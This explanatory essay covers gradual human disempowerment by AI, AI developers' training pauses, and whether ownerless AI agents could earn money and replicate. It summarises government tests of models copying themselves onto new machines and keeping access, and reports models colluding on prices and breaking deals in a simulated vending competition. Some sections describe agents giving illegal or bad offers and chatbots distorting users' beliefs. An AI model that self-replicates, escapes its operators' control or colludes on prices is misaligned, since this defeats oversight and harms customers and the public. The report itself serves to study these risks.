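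It also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay hasn't yet affected anything Anthropic's customers can buy, so it is too early to say whether they will leave.

The share price doesn't show much about what investors thought of the six-week delay either, because it was moving too much for other reasons. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but the funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy them that day. The shares had fallen below their initial offer price the week before, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

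Chief executives announced these pauses, so the pauses are better evidence about managers than about owners. UNN describes investors as wanting new models as quickly as possible. If that's right, shareholders with more control might have chosen less restraint. Their control would then have kept the company serving its owners but made it riskier for everyone else.

Amodei also claims that restraint can help a company compete. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own standards are far too low. Both could be true, because companies might copy one another's safety practices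 while the danger grew faster than the practices improved.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. He wants a law that would make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and he argues that only a law can make everyone comply. Anthropic's own wait of 14 days is much shorter. The difference is what one would expect if a company can afford a long wait only when its competitors have to wait too. (Critics of government intervention, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, worry that it would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead.)

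### A delay that happens once, and one that repeats

A company can recover much more easily from a single six-week delay than from a delay in every generation of models. A developer that produces a new generation every 182 days would complete about ten in five years. Waiting 14 days each time would reduce this to 9.3, and waiting 90 days would reduce it to 6.7. These are the largest possible losses, because people and older models could continue research during each wait.

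The same wait sets a developer back more if AI speeds up development. If a new generation took only 30 days, waiting 14 days could make each cycle almost 50% longer, and waiting 90 days could make it four times as long. A developer might therefore keep its promise for years, then find the delay too damaging to accept just as AI began to do most of the research.

Monitoring that takes a fixed share of computing power is easier to live with than having a person approve each decision while thousands of AI agents wait. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the models themselves use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. A developer that had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored everything would have about 83% left for its models. If it and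 an unmonitored rival both doubled their computing power every year, the developer would stay about three months behind, but it wouldn't fall further behind unless the rival could use its lead to grow faster.

Restraint would look commercially viable if a developer waited between several generations of models and still kept its customers, staff and investors, while rivals that didn't wait gained no lasting lead. This would count only if outside evaluators knew the real schedule. One pause by a company that had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market is weak evidence, because few companies have that much money to fall back on.

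Companies would seem unable to stay cautious under competition if developers repeatedly shortened their waits after a competitor released a better model, or if investors removed chief executives who refused to shorten them. Anthropic's decision in February is some evidence of this, although a company can also drop a pledge because it no longer thinks the pledge is sensible. The evidence would be stronger if careful companies in several industries lost business to careless ones, and the careless ones kept growing after their mistakes became public.

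## Can an AI agent own, earn and expand on its own?

Companies that delegate decisions to AI still have shareholders, or at least a foundation's board, who can take the decisions back. An autonomous economic agent might have neither. To become a growth centre, it would have to hold property, earn more than it costs to run, obtain computers to run on, and survive attempts to stop it. Critch assumes all four in his story of organisations that run themselves, but an agent that lacks any one of them will stay small or depend on people.

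### A company with nobody in it

No major legal system treats an AI system as a person, so an AI system can't own a shop. A company can, because the law treats companies as persons that hold property, sign contracts and go to court. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could use this status by controlling a company without any human members. He had in mind the limited liability company (LLC), whose members can write most of its rules themselves. His method has three steps:

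1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's rule book, which obliges the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She resigns, and nobody replaces her.

The company still exists, and the program now decides how to spend its money. A model law that several American states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Two LLCs could also each be the other's only member, so neither would ever be without a member.

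Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took the argument further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He thought software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human in charge. A state that banned such companies might lose them, and their fees, to a state that didn't. LoPucki expected these companies to do best at crime, because the threat of prison wouldn't deter the software running them.

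Other lawyers doubt that the method would work. Matthew Scherer argued in 2019 that courts would be unlikely to accept a company with no members, since legislators wrote the law for businesses with people behind them. Even if a court did, the company would own the property and the program would only control it, so a judge could still put someone else in charge. American banks also generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human, although another company can manage an LLC there.

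Recent law has mostly gone against AI personhood. American courts have ruled that an AI system can't be the inventor on a patent or the author of a copyrighted work, and Britain's Supreme Court has ruled the same way on patents. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Union never adopted the idea. None of this clearly rules out Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the company rather than the AI. But nobody seems to have tested the scheme in court, so even if his reading is right, an agent might still struggle to get a bank account.

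### Money without a name

An AI agent can use a cryptocurrency wallet to pay for things even though it legally owns nothing. Anyone with the wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what the wallet contains, and the network doesn't check whether the key holder is a person.

The developers who build an agent usually also know its key and could empty the wallet. To prevent this, they can create the key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't read. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he whose passwords and wallet key were generated this way. Its developers couldn't post or spend as the agent during its run, though a timer was set to release the credentials afterwards.

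The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that developers increasingly let AI agents handle money. It examined more than 1,000 finance tools published for agents. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let an agent make transfers or trades itself, instead of only reading and analysing data.

But a wallet lets an agent hold money without giving it legal protection. If someone tricks it out of its money, it can't sue. It can buy computing power from a seller who accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't check who is buying, but it would struggle to rent a shop or employ a cleaner. An agent with only a wallet is therefore limited to the parts of the economy that don't require signed contracts, and these are small.

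### Simulated vending machines

Most experiments on whether AI can run a business profitably have used very simple businesses. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of the testing company Andon Labs, gave AI models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The models had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. *Vending-Bench* ran each model five times and scored it on its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

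| Who ran the machine | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one attempt | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model beat the person on average, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock products that hadn't arrived yet, decided that the business had failed, and tried to contact the FBI when it kept being charged the $2 fee. Much of the apparent profit was unsold stock, which an agent can't use to pay for its computing. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. The score also didn't deduct the cost of computing.

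A harder version scores agents only on the cash they have left after a simulated year, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 in first place with $7,204, about a ninth of that. According to its description, agents are told that computing costs $100 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), and a run takes 60 to 100 million tokens. That comes to $6,000–10,000 a year, so a modest change in the price of computing could matter as much as a change in business skill.

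Newer models do better. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 in a version with three competing machines. The $63,000 estimate isn't a fair comparison for this result, because competitors were taking some of the customers. The models could email one another, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real companies that agreed on prices like this could face prosecution.

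Researchers have since built simulated supermarkets, online shops and groups of shops that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several of these simulations. They make models easier to compare, but their customers are also simulated, so a good score doesn't show that real people would buy anything.

### Shops with real customers

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius hadn't been told that the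 wholesaler was Andon Labs.

The second phase used newer models and better tools, such as a stock list that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, which approved about eight lenient deals for each one it refused. Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and nearly agreed to an onion contract that American law forbids. Staff stepped in both times. Claudius also had to check with a person before it bought anything, and people still delivered the goods.

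Anthropic's employees enjoyed trying to trick the agent running the shop, which made them harder to serve than ordinary customers. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom was even harder on its agents. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handled hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves. The shop's website describes it as "AI-owned", and Luna signs as "Owner". But KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the shop's owners supplied $100,000 and a three-year lease, and doubted that Luna would make a profit within three months, as it had forecast.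 According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs legally employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay.

Early coverage put the shop's total sales at about $2,000. Two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost nearly $7,000 a month before rent. Luna could hire staff and order stock, but it had spent far more of its founders' money than it had earned.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Besides doing physical work, the staff caught mistakes that would have cost money. An agent without owners would have to pay for that help out of its earnings.

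### How long does an agent have to last?

A profitable agent can expand only if it lasts long enough to reinvest its profit. Suppose an agent earns $600 a month and spends $450 on computing and other costs, so it saves $150 a month. If setting up a copy of itself costs $900, the agent must last six months to fund one.

More generally, let *e* be what an agent earns each month, *c* what it spends, *k* the price of a copy and *L* the average number of months an agent lasts. Over its life, an agent can fund on average at most

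(*e* − *c*) × *L* / *k*

copies. The population can grow only if this is more than one, so in the example agents have to last longer than six months on average.

In practice they would have to last longer still, because an agent that stops after five months has saved $750 but has not copied itself. Suppose 100 agents start with no savings and face the same risk of shutdown every month. If they last 12 months on average, about 61 will survive the first six months and each fund a copy, making about 120 agents. If they last six months on average, only about 37 will survive, making 74 with their copies. The population holds steady if half the agents survive long enough to copy themselves, which requires an average life of about 8.7 months.

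Small changes in prices make a large difference, because the agent's profit is a thin margin between two larger sums:

| Case | Earnings | Costs | Price of a copy | Months to fund a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $600 | $450 | $900 | 6 |
| Copies compete for the same customers | $500 | $450 | $900 | 18 |
| Running costs halve | $600 | $225 | $900 | 2.4 |
| The agent needs $150 of human help a month | $600 | $600 | $900 | Never |

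The second case is the most likely problem. Copies of a translation agent all sell translations, so each new copy pushes the price down unless it finds new customers. Cheaper computing would help, but human-owned competitors would also benefit and cut their prices.

An ownerless agent has one advantage over those competitors because it pays no dividends and can reinvest everything it earns. The advantage is small if the other firms' owners take only 1% of earnings, and an owner can also rescue a firm after a bad month. Ownerless agents therefore seem more likely to survive as a small part of the economy than to displace firms with owners, at least while both use the same software.

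### Spore.fun

The best-documented attempt to build a population of self-funding agents is Spore.fun, which the developer Marvin Tong and the computing network Phala launched in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a four-month study of it, based on the original agent's 17,214 posts on the social network X, public transaction records, and interviews with two developers.

Each agent started by issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly as a joke or a bet. It promoted the coin on X and paid for its computing with the proceeds. If its coins reached a combined value of $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If they didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to delete itself.

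The copying worked. The original agent had two offspring, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one. Dividing each generation by the one before gives the number of offspring per agent:

| Generation | Agents | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

From the third generation on, agents produced too few offspring to replace themselves. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000, enough to cover the example agent's costs of $450 a month for 21 years. A single burst of popularity can therefore keep an agent running for a very long time, but the original's offspring didn't inherit its popularity.

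Hu and Rong's evidence contradicts Phala's advertised claim that the agents "evolve without human intervention". Traders known as snipers, many of them automated, bought up new coins the moment they appeared and ruined the first round of launches. The developers hastily wrote a fix, and when it annoyed ordinary buyers they wrote another. They also kept a switch that could shut down any agent. Holders of a parent agent's coins could vote on the traits of its offspring, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

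People also supplied the money. They bought the coins during a craze, mostly hoping to sell them for more, so the agents depended on speculation and had no service that customers needed every month. An earlier agent, Terminal of Truths, also started with people's money. Andy Ayrey created it as performance art, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. A meme coin associated with it later peaked at about $1 billion in value. Hu and Rong treat this as a sign of what agents could do independently, but a gift from a famous investor is hard to repeat.

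Trade between agents doesn't solve the problem either. Marginal Revolution's *No, DataCenters are Not Crowding-Out Other Investments* also quotes an account of an experiment in which 16 agents each received 1,000 satoshis, a hundred-thousandth of a bitcoin. After 100 rounds, four had roughly doubled their money, two had nothing, and the three richest held more than half of the money. If agents only pass the same coins around, one agent's gain is another's loss, and none can pay a computing bill for long unless somebody outside the group buys something from them.

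Earlier work avoided these difficulties by using worthless money. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that could copy itself on a cryptocurrency network. It ran in 2022 on a test network, where the coins are free. The test showed that the copying procedure worked, but not whether anyone would pay for it.

### Finding computers and keeping them

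*Conversable Complexity* (2026) summarises an argument from later work by Hu and Rong that an agent's autonomy depends on infrastructure as well as on its AI model's abilities. Spore.fun's agents rented sealed chips on a network that takes cryptocurrency. A sealed chip stops the machine's owner from reading the agent's key, but not from unplugging the machine.

The agents also depended on X to find buyers. X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. X could therefore have cut off the agents' income by changing a policy, even if the change wasn't aimed at Spore.fun. Many agents also run on models hosted by the companies that developed them, and those companies can close the accounts the agents use.

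That last form of control disappears if the agent has its own copy of the model. In *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects such agents to spread as far as the available computing power allows once models that anyone can download become good enough to run them. The agents would still need machines and electricity, most of which belong to someone.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models have the skills to copy themselves onto other computers. Its tests include simplified versions of passing a bank's identity checks, buying computing power, copying a model onto a new machine and keeping access to it. On 11 such tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

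The models were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at the later steps. An agent would need to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, for example, would complete all four only 13% of the time. It might be able to try again, but a failed attempt could alert somebody. The institute concludes that models are unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The UK government adds that the report describes controlled tests and isn't a forecast or an assessment of real-world risk.

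The institute also found no evidence that models try to copy themselves unprompted. Its tests cover models released up to October 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models don't seem to have been trying to spread during that incident either, but it makes it harder to rely on test environments to contain an agent that does try.

An agent that stole its computing power wouldn't have to earn anything. Marginal Revolution quotes researchers who think small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between household devices such as smart ovens. In their tests, one small model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. They expect a population of these copies to take days to double. The devices' owners would pay for the electricity, so the population would grow as long as the models copied themselves faster than people removed them. This would be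 a serious security problem, but it would resemble a computer virus more than a firm, and it wouldn't show that an agent could support itself by selling something.

### Should the law let AI systems own things?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with their own goals and enough power to threaten people should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Under present law, people can switch such a system off or take whatever it has. The system therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who realise this have a reason to attack even sooner. Salib and Goldstein argue that with these rights, both sides would gain more from trade than from fighting.

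Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to an AI system, and being left alone without property is worth 6. If lawful trade is worth an extra 1 a year, peace becomes the better choice once the system can count on more than four years of trade. Trade also gives people a reason to keep the peace. Promises of kind treatment might not make peace the better choice, because the system would have to trust people to keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them.

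Legal ownership would also make agents easier to govern. If an agent has a registered company, the government can tax it and a court can freeze its bank account. If the law gives agents no way to hold money, those that seek it will use secret wallets, which the authorities can neither tax nor freeze.

The argument's main weakness is that it depends on people having something to sell. Trade protects people while AI systems need their work, land or cooperation. If a closed production loop could supply everything such a system needed, trade with people might be worth very little to it, and their land might be worth more to it than good relations with them. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore likely to work best early on, while AI systems still depend on people. Property rights that people grant then could be hard to take back.

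Lawful ownership would also let AI systems keep their earnings, so they could be the newcomers that Millidge's comparison with the aristocracy requires. An agent with property rights could save for centuries without retiring or leaving its money to anyone. Governments could tax it, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes, but a rich agent could use its money to lobby against the tax.

LoPucki's concern about crime applies here too. A fine would deter an agent designed to make money, but an agent with no assets left could ignore it, and a copy might continue the business under a different name. A person could also set up an agent to do something illegal and claim it had acted alone. Requiring agents to carry insurance might help, since insurers would refuse to cover the worst ones, but only if other businesses refused to deal with uninsured agents.

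The case for ownership is weak for present systems. Claudius and Luna gave no sign of needing property rights to keep them peaceful, and both relied on people to correct them. Someone responsible for an agent's debts has a reason to watch what it does, and would lose that reason if the agent owned itself. Salib and Goldstein's argument applies to much more capable systems, and it would be easier to judge if somebody had shown that an agent could support itself.

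### What would count as growth without help?

None of the published experiments shows self-sustaining growth, because each had outside support. Project Vend had help from Anthropic's staff, Luna had $100,000 and a lease, and Spore.fun benefited from a speculative craze and from developers who wrote emergency fixes.

A convincing trial would give a group of agents a fixed sum and no way to get more from their developers. The agents would sell to repeat customers who had no connection with the project and no stake in its success. They would pay their taxes and the full price of the computing and human labour they used. The developers would announce in advance that they wouldn't repair or promote the agents, and an outside accountant would separate sales from gifts, investments and gains on the agents' own coins.

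The number of agents would then have to keep rising for several generations, with earnings from sales paying for each copy. Two years would be a sensible minimum for agents like those in the example, since that allows time for four rounds of copying and for most crazes to pass. At some point, an important supplier, such as the agents' model developer or main sales platform, should cut them off without warning. If they found a replacement and kept multiplying, they would have passed the hardest part of the test.

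Such agents would be independent of their makers, though they would still need people to buy what they sold.

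## Could people notice the change and reverse it?

While AI agents still need human customers, people can step in when something goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms, states and culture could weaken one another as all three come to need people less. Many would instead expect one institution to correct another, since a government can regulate firms, voters can replace a government, and campaigners can change what voters want.

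### How trouble could spread

Companies, governments and cultures can influence one another for good or ill. A government can make cigarette companies print health warnings, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway lawmakers and public attitudes. States have used their control of information to justify seizing property, and popular beliefs have helped justify discriminatory laws. A company that replaced all its workers could still lobby against rules that protect people.

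The same incentives also act on firms, states and culture. AI companies profit from blocking some regulations, governments want better AI than their rivals have, and some people with AI partners want to reduce the stigma. Backups are less useful when they fail together. Suppose each of the three has a 20% chance of turning against human interests. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. If one cause drives all of them, it could be as high as 20%. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how closely the failures would be linked, though their conclusion depends heavily on it.

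Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. Their main example is a state that taxes AI companies and shares out the money. Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 a year and pays $15,000 in tax. If she stops working, the government loses $15,000 and a hospital loses a nurse. Then a machine takes her job, and the government pays her $45,000 a year from its taxes on AI. She has as much to spend as before, but the government would now save $45,000 a year by stopping the payments. She has lost the leverage she had over the state, which can now put pressure on her by threatening her income.

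Other remedies have similar drawbacks. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials gain power over what citizens see and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state would reduce that danger, but would also make the state more vulnerable if AI changed what voters believed.

Kulveit returns to the subject in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, where he complains that critics keep moving the problem from one part of society to another. When he says that people will lose economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that the state may stop listening, they rely on democratic institutions and culture, and when he doubts culture, they suggest an economic or political fix. He finds each reply reasonable by itself, but thinks critics forget that every system they turn to is also losing its need for people.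 He is similarly wary of relying on future AI to solve the problem, because powerful companies or governments will probably have built that AI, so it may not represent ordinary people.

This is a fair complaint about critics who keep changing their answer. It's less fair to someone who consistently says that, for example, courts will keep working, because that person may be right. One commenter on the post says that if critics think the state will handle it, Kulveit should work through what the state might look like in five years.

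Another commenter asks why modern economies already support so many people who contribute little to them. Children, many disabled people and most pensioners do no paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them. According to a reply, this is partly because working people care about their relatives. If so, a pensioner is safe partly because the state needs her son's work, and her position could get worse once it needs neither of them. But she also votes, and most voters expect to grow old. Existing welfare states are therefore some evidence against Kulveit's fears, though they have all relied on human workers.

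### Would anyone notice?

A factory closure makes the news, but officials can ask AI systems for advice slightly more often every month without anyone reporting it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, thinks this difference in visibility could do lasting damage. Governments spend their money and attention on visible emergencies, so they keep moving the analysts who study slow changes to the latest crisis. Eventually nobody is left who can study those changes, and handing more decisions to AI looks sensible.

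In Sahoo's simulations, institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, only extend this to 25 to 35 years. A simulation can't establish these timescales, because nobody has observed a government that runs on AI systems. The mechanism is more believable, since governments do cut long-term work during emergencies.

People may also ignore warnings about AI because similar warnings were wrong before. One of Kulveit's commenters points out that people have complained about new technology for centuries while life has mostly improved.

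Some slow changes are easy to see, however. Governments know their populations are ageing because somebody counts births and deaths every year. Whether people notice that they are losing influence may also depend on whether anyone measures it, and on what they compare the result with. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002. The study found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If researchers found in 2035 that American voters had little influence over policy, they couldn't blame AI without knowing how much influence voters had before.

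### What people could measure now

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to report AI's share of GDP separately from the shares that go to labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, how many major company decisions AI mostly makes, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. Some of these would be much easier to collect than others:

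| Measure | Can anyone collect it now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of GDP | Yes, from official statistics | People may own the machines that replace them |
| AI's share of GDP | Only roughly, from spending on AI services and computing | AI and people often produce something together |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Partly, if banks and payment companies label agents' payments | Private cryptocurrency wallets don't show who approved a payment |
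| Major decisions made by AI | Inside a company that keeps good records | A director's signature doesn't show who really decided |
| AI's share of popular content | Roughly, by sampling | Many works mix human and AI writing |

AI's share of GDP is hard to calculate. Suppose a hospital charges $100 for a scan, which software reads and a doctor spends a minute checking. The hospital pays $4 for the software, so an accountant might credit AI with $4. If a doctor would have charged $40 to read the scan unaided, someone else might credit AI with nearly $40. Neither figure would measure whether patients were better off.

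Spending by AI agents without human approval seems the best thing to measure first, because approving payments is a power that people have directly given up. A bank could ask its business customers to mark payments that an agent made without approval. The definition would have to exclude standing orders and ordinary trading programs, which have moved money without individual approval for years.

Companies could also record how often people reject what AI proposes. If directors approve all 500 proposals they see in a year, either the proposals are excellent or the directors aren't really checking. An outside auditor could find out which by planting a few bad proposals.

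Collecting data isn't enough if nobody has to act on it. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* gives the example of American schools, where a Harvard researcher dates a long decline in learning to changes that weakened test-based accountability. He describes the old tests as an early warning system that policymakers switched off. A government could also abandon its measures of AI if it didn't like the results.

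### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how chatbots might distort individual people's beliefs and choices. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a tool designed to protect users' privacy. Two of the four did the work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

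They looked for conversations that might give someone false beliefs, replace her moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or write a public comment for her that doesn't say what she thinks.

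Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a risk factor rather than a harm. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Even a low rate can affect many people. At a rate of one in 2,000, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe ones.

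The study mostly measures potential harm, because transcripts rarely show what users did next. In a few cases, they show that users sent messages Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025, though this could be because different people were giving feedback. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests that users may not notice the problem, and that a company that trained its chatbot to earn their approval might make it worse.

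The study covers something much narrower than the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. A woman could use chatbots wisely and see exactly what was happening to the economy, yet have no way to affect it because nobody needed her work or counted her vote. A powerful minister could also be disempowered in the study's sense if he let a chatbot write all his letters.

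Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could be connected. Before people have to compete with independent AI systems, they will probably have to compete with people who use AI. If teams of people and AI work faster but drift away from what their human members value, the economy could start to drift from those values too while people still have jobs.

### What each remedy would restore

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The remedies restore different things, so a country might need several.

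Broad ownership of AI companies would replace wages with dividends. Suppose the companies earn $2 trillion a year for their owners, and 250 million adults share half of the stock equally. Each adult would receive $4,000 a year, which is far less than a salary but could be enough to live on if profits grew tenfold. The shares wouldn't give anyone much control, and an adult with one five-hundred-millionth of the stock has no reason to study the accounts. A public fund could vote on everyone's behalf, but then whoever ran the fund, probably the state, would have the power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent individual people and can keep up with other AI systems. Such a delegate could give small shareholders influence again if it were loyal to them and not to the company that built it.

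Taxes on AI income would let people keep buying things, so firms would still have human customers. But everyone who lived on the proceeds would be in the nurse's position. A constitutional guarantee would make her payment harder to cut, but judges would have to enforce it against a government that didn't need her. Kulveit and colleagues also propose using the money to subsidise human jobs, but this would improve her bargaining position only if some work depended on her. If she were paid to sit beside a machine that ran without her, even a year-long strike would disrupt nothing.

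Requiring people to approve important decisions would restore some explicit control, but approval can easily become a formality. A manager who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Human approval therefore makes most sense for a few decisions that are hard to undo, such as using weapons or changing who controls an AI system. Sahoo would deliberately keep some government decisions slow, because people who never make difficult decisions lose the ability to make them.

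Limits on what AI systems can own would prevent wealth from passing to agents that answer to nobody. One of Kulveit's commenters expects such limits to last, because giving AI systems strong property rights would make them more expensive to use. That is plausible for companies, which would rather keep what their AI systems earn. But a ban on AI systems owning property wouldn't achieve much if an AI system could run a company that a person owned in name only, and it might lead other agents to keep money in secret wallets. A ban would still be easier to pass now, when few people would lose anything from it, than after such agents had become rich enough to lobby.

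Agreements between companies or countries would address the competitive pressure that undermines the other remedies. If everyone has to keep human approval, nobody loses business by keeping it. But whoever doesn't sign could pull ahead. AI developers have paused training without waiting for their rivals, but they give up much less in a short pause than they would under a permanent limit.

Sahoo also proposes separating the systems so that trouble in one spreads less easily, for instance by limiting how money moves between them and restricting companies' political speech. This is the most direct answer to mutual weakening, but a country would have to pass laws against corporate influence while companies still had that influence.

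### A pause in Texas

Texas showed in 2026 that a government could still slow the AI industry's expansion. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main power grid until an audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed a study to determine how much power the first group of projects could have.

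Abbott did this with a letter. Data centres had become unpopular with voters of both parties, and he faced an election in November. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt the projects until lawmakers passed stricter rules. Voters could put pressure on the data centres without working for them or buying anything from them. This is good evidence that explicit control still works, but not that it would survive decoupling, because Texas still depends on its residents for almost everything.

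The audit also shows that companies are more likely to disclose information when they face a penalty for refusing. According to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, state regulators had earlier asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. In the audit, Abbott could refuse projects a connection, and ERCOT had responses from 95% of them by 3 December, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports. But when ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, they were free to refuse, and only six projects were open to it.

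The Texas audit asked who owned and controlled each project, how its developers had paid for it, and what tax breaks it received. Some of the answers would help researchers who want to know whom data centres serve. But the audit covered only part of the industry. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) put the original number of audited projects well below the 1,800 waiting for a connection. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that Governor Abbott's order might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to data centres that generate all their own power. The state's agriculture commissioner called the order "all hat and no cattle", meaning all talk and no action.

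Parts of the pause also ended early. In November the state's environmental regulator started reviewing data-centre permits again, saying it had heard that the audit was complete. It soon issued an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Yet on 3 December ERCOT was still working on the audit, which it planned to finish by 10 December and present a week later. Hinojosa, who takes office in January, may find it harder to stop projects that already have permits.

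The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it has the same weakness as the first Texas survey. A company that breaks it may be embarrassed, but it doesn't lose anything it needs. State laws that require audits are stronger in principle because companies can't opt out of them. But an audit only produces information, and somebody has to be able to act on it, as Texas could by refusing to supply electricity.

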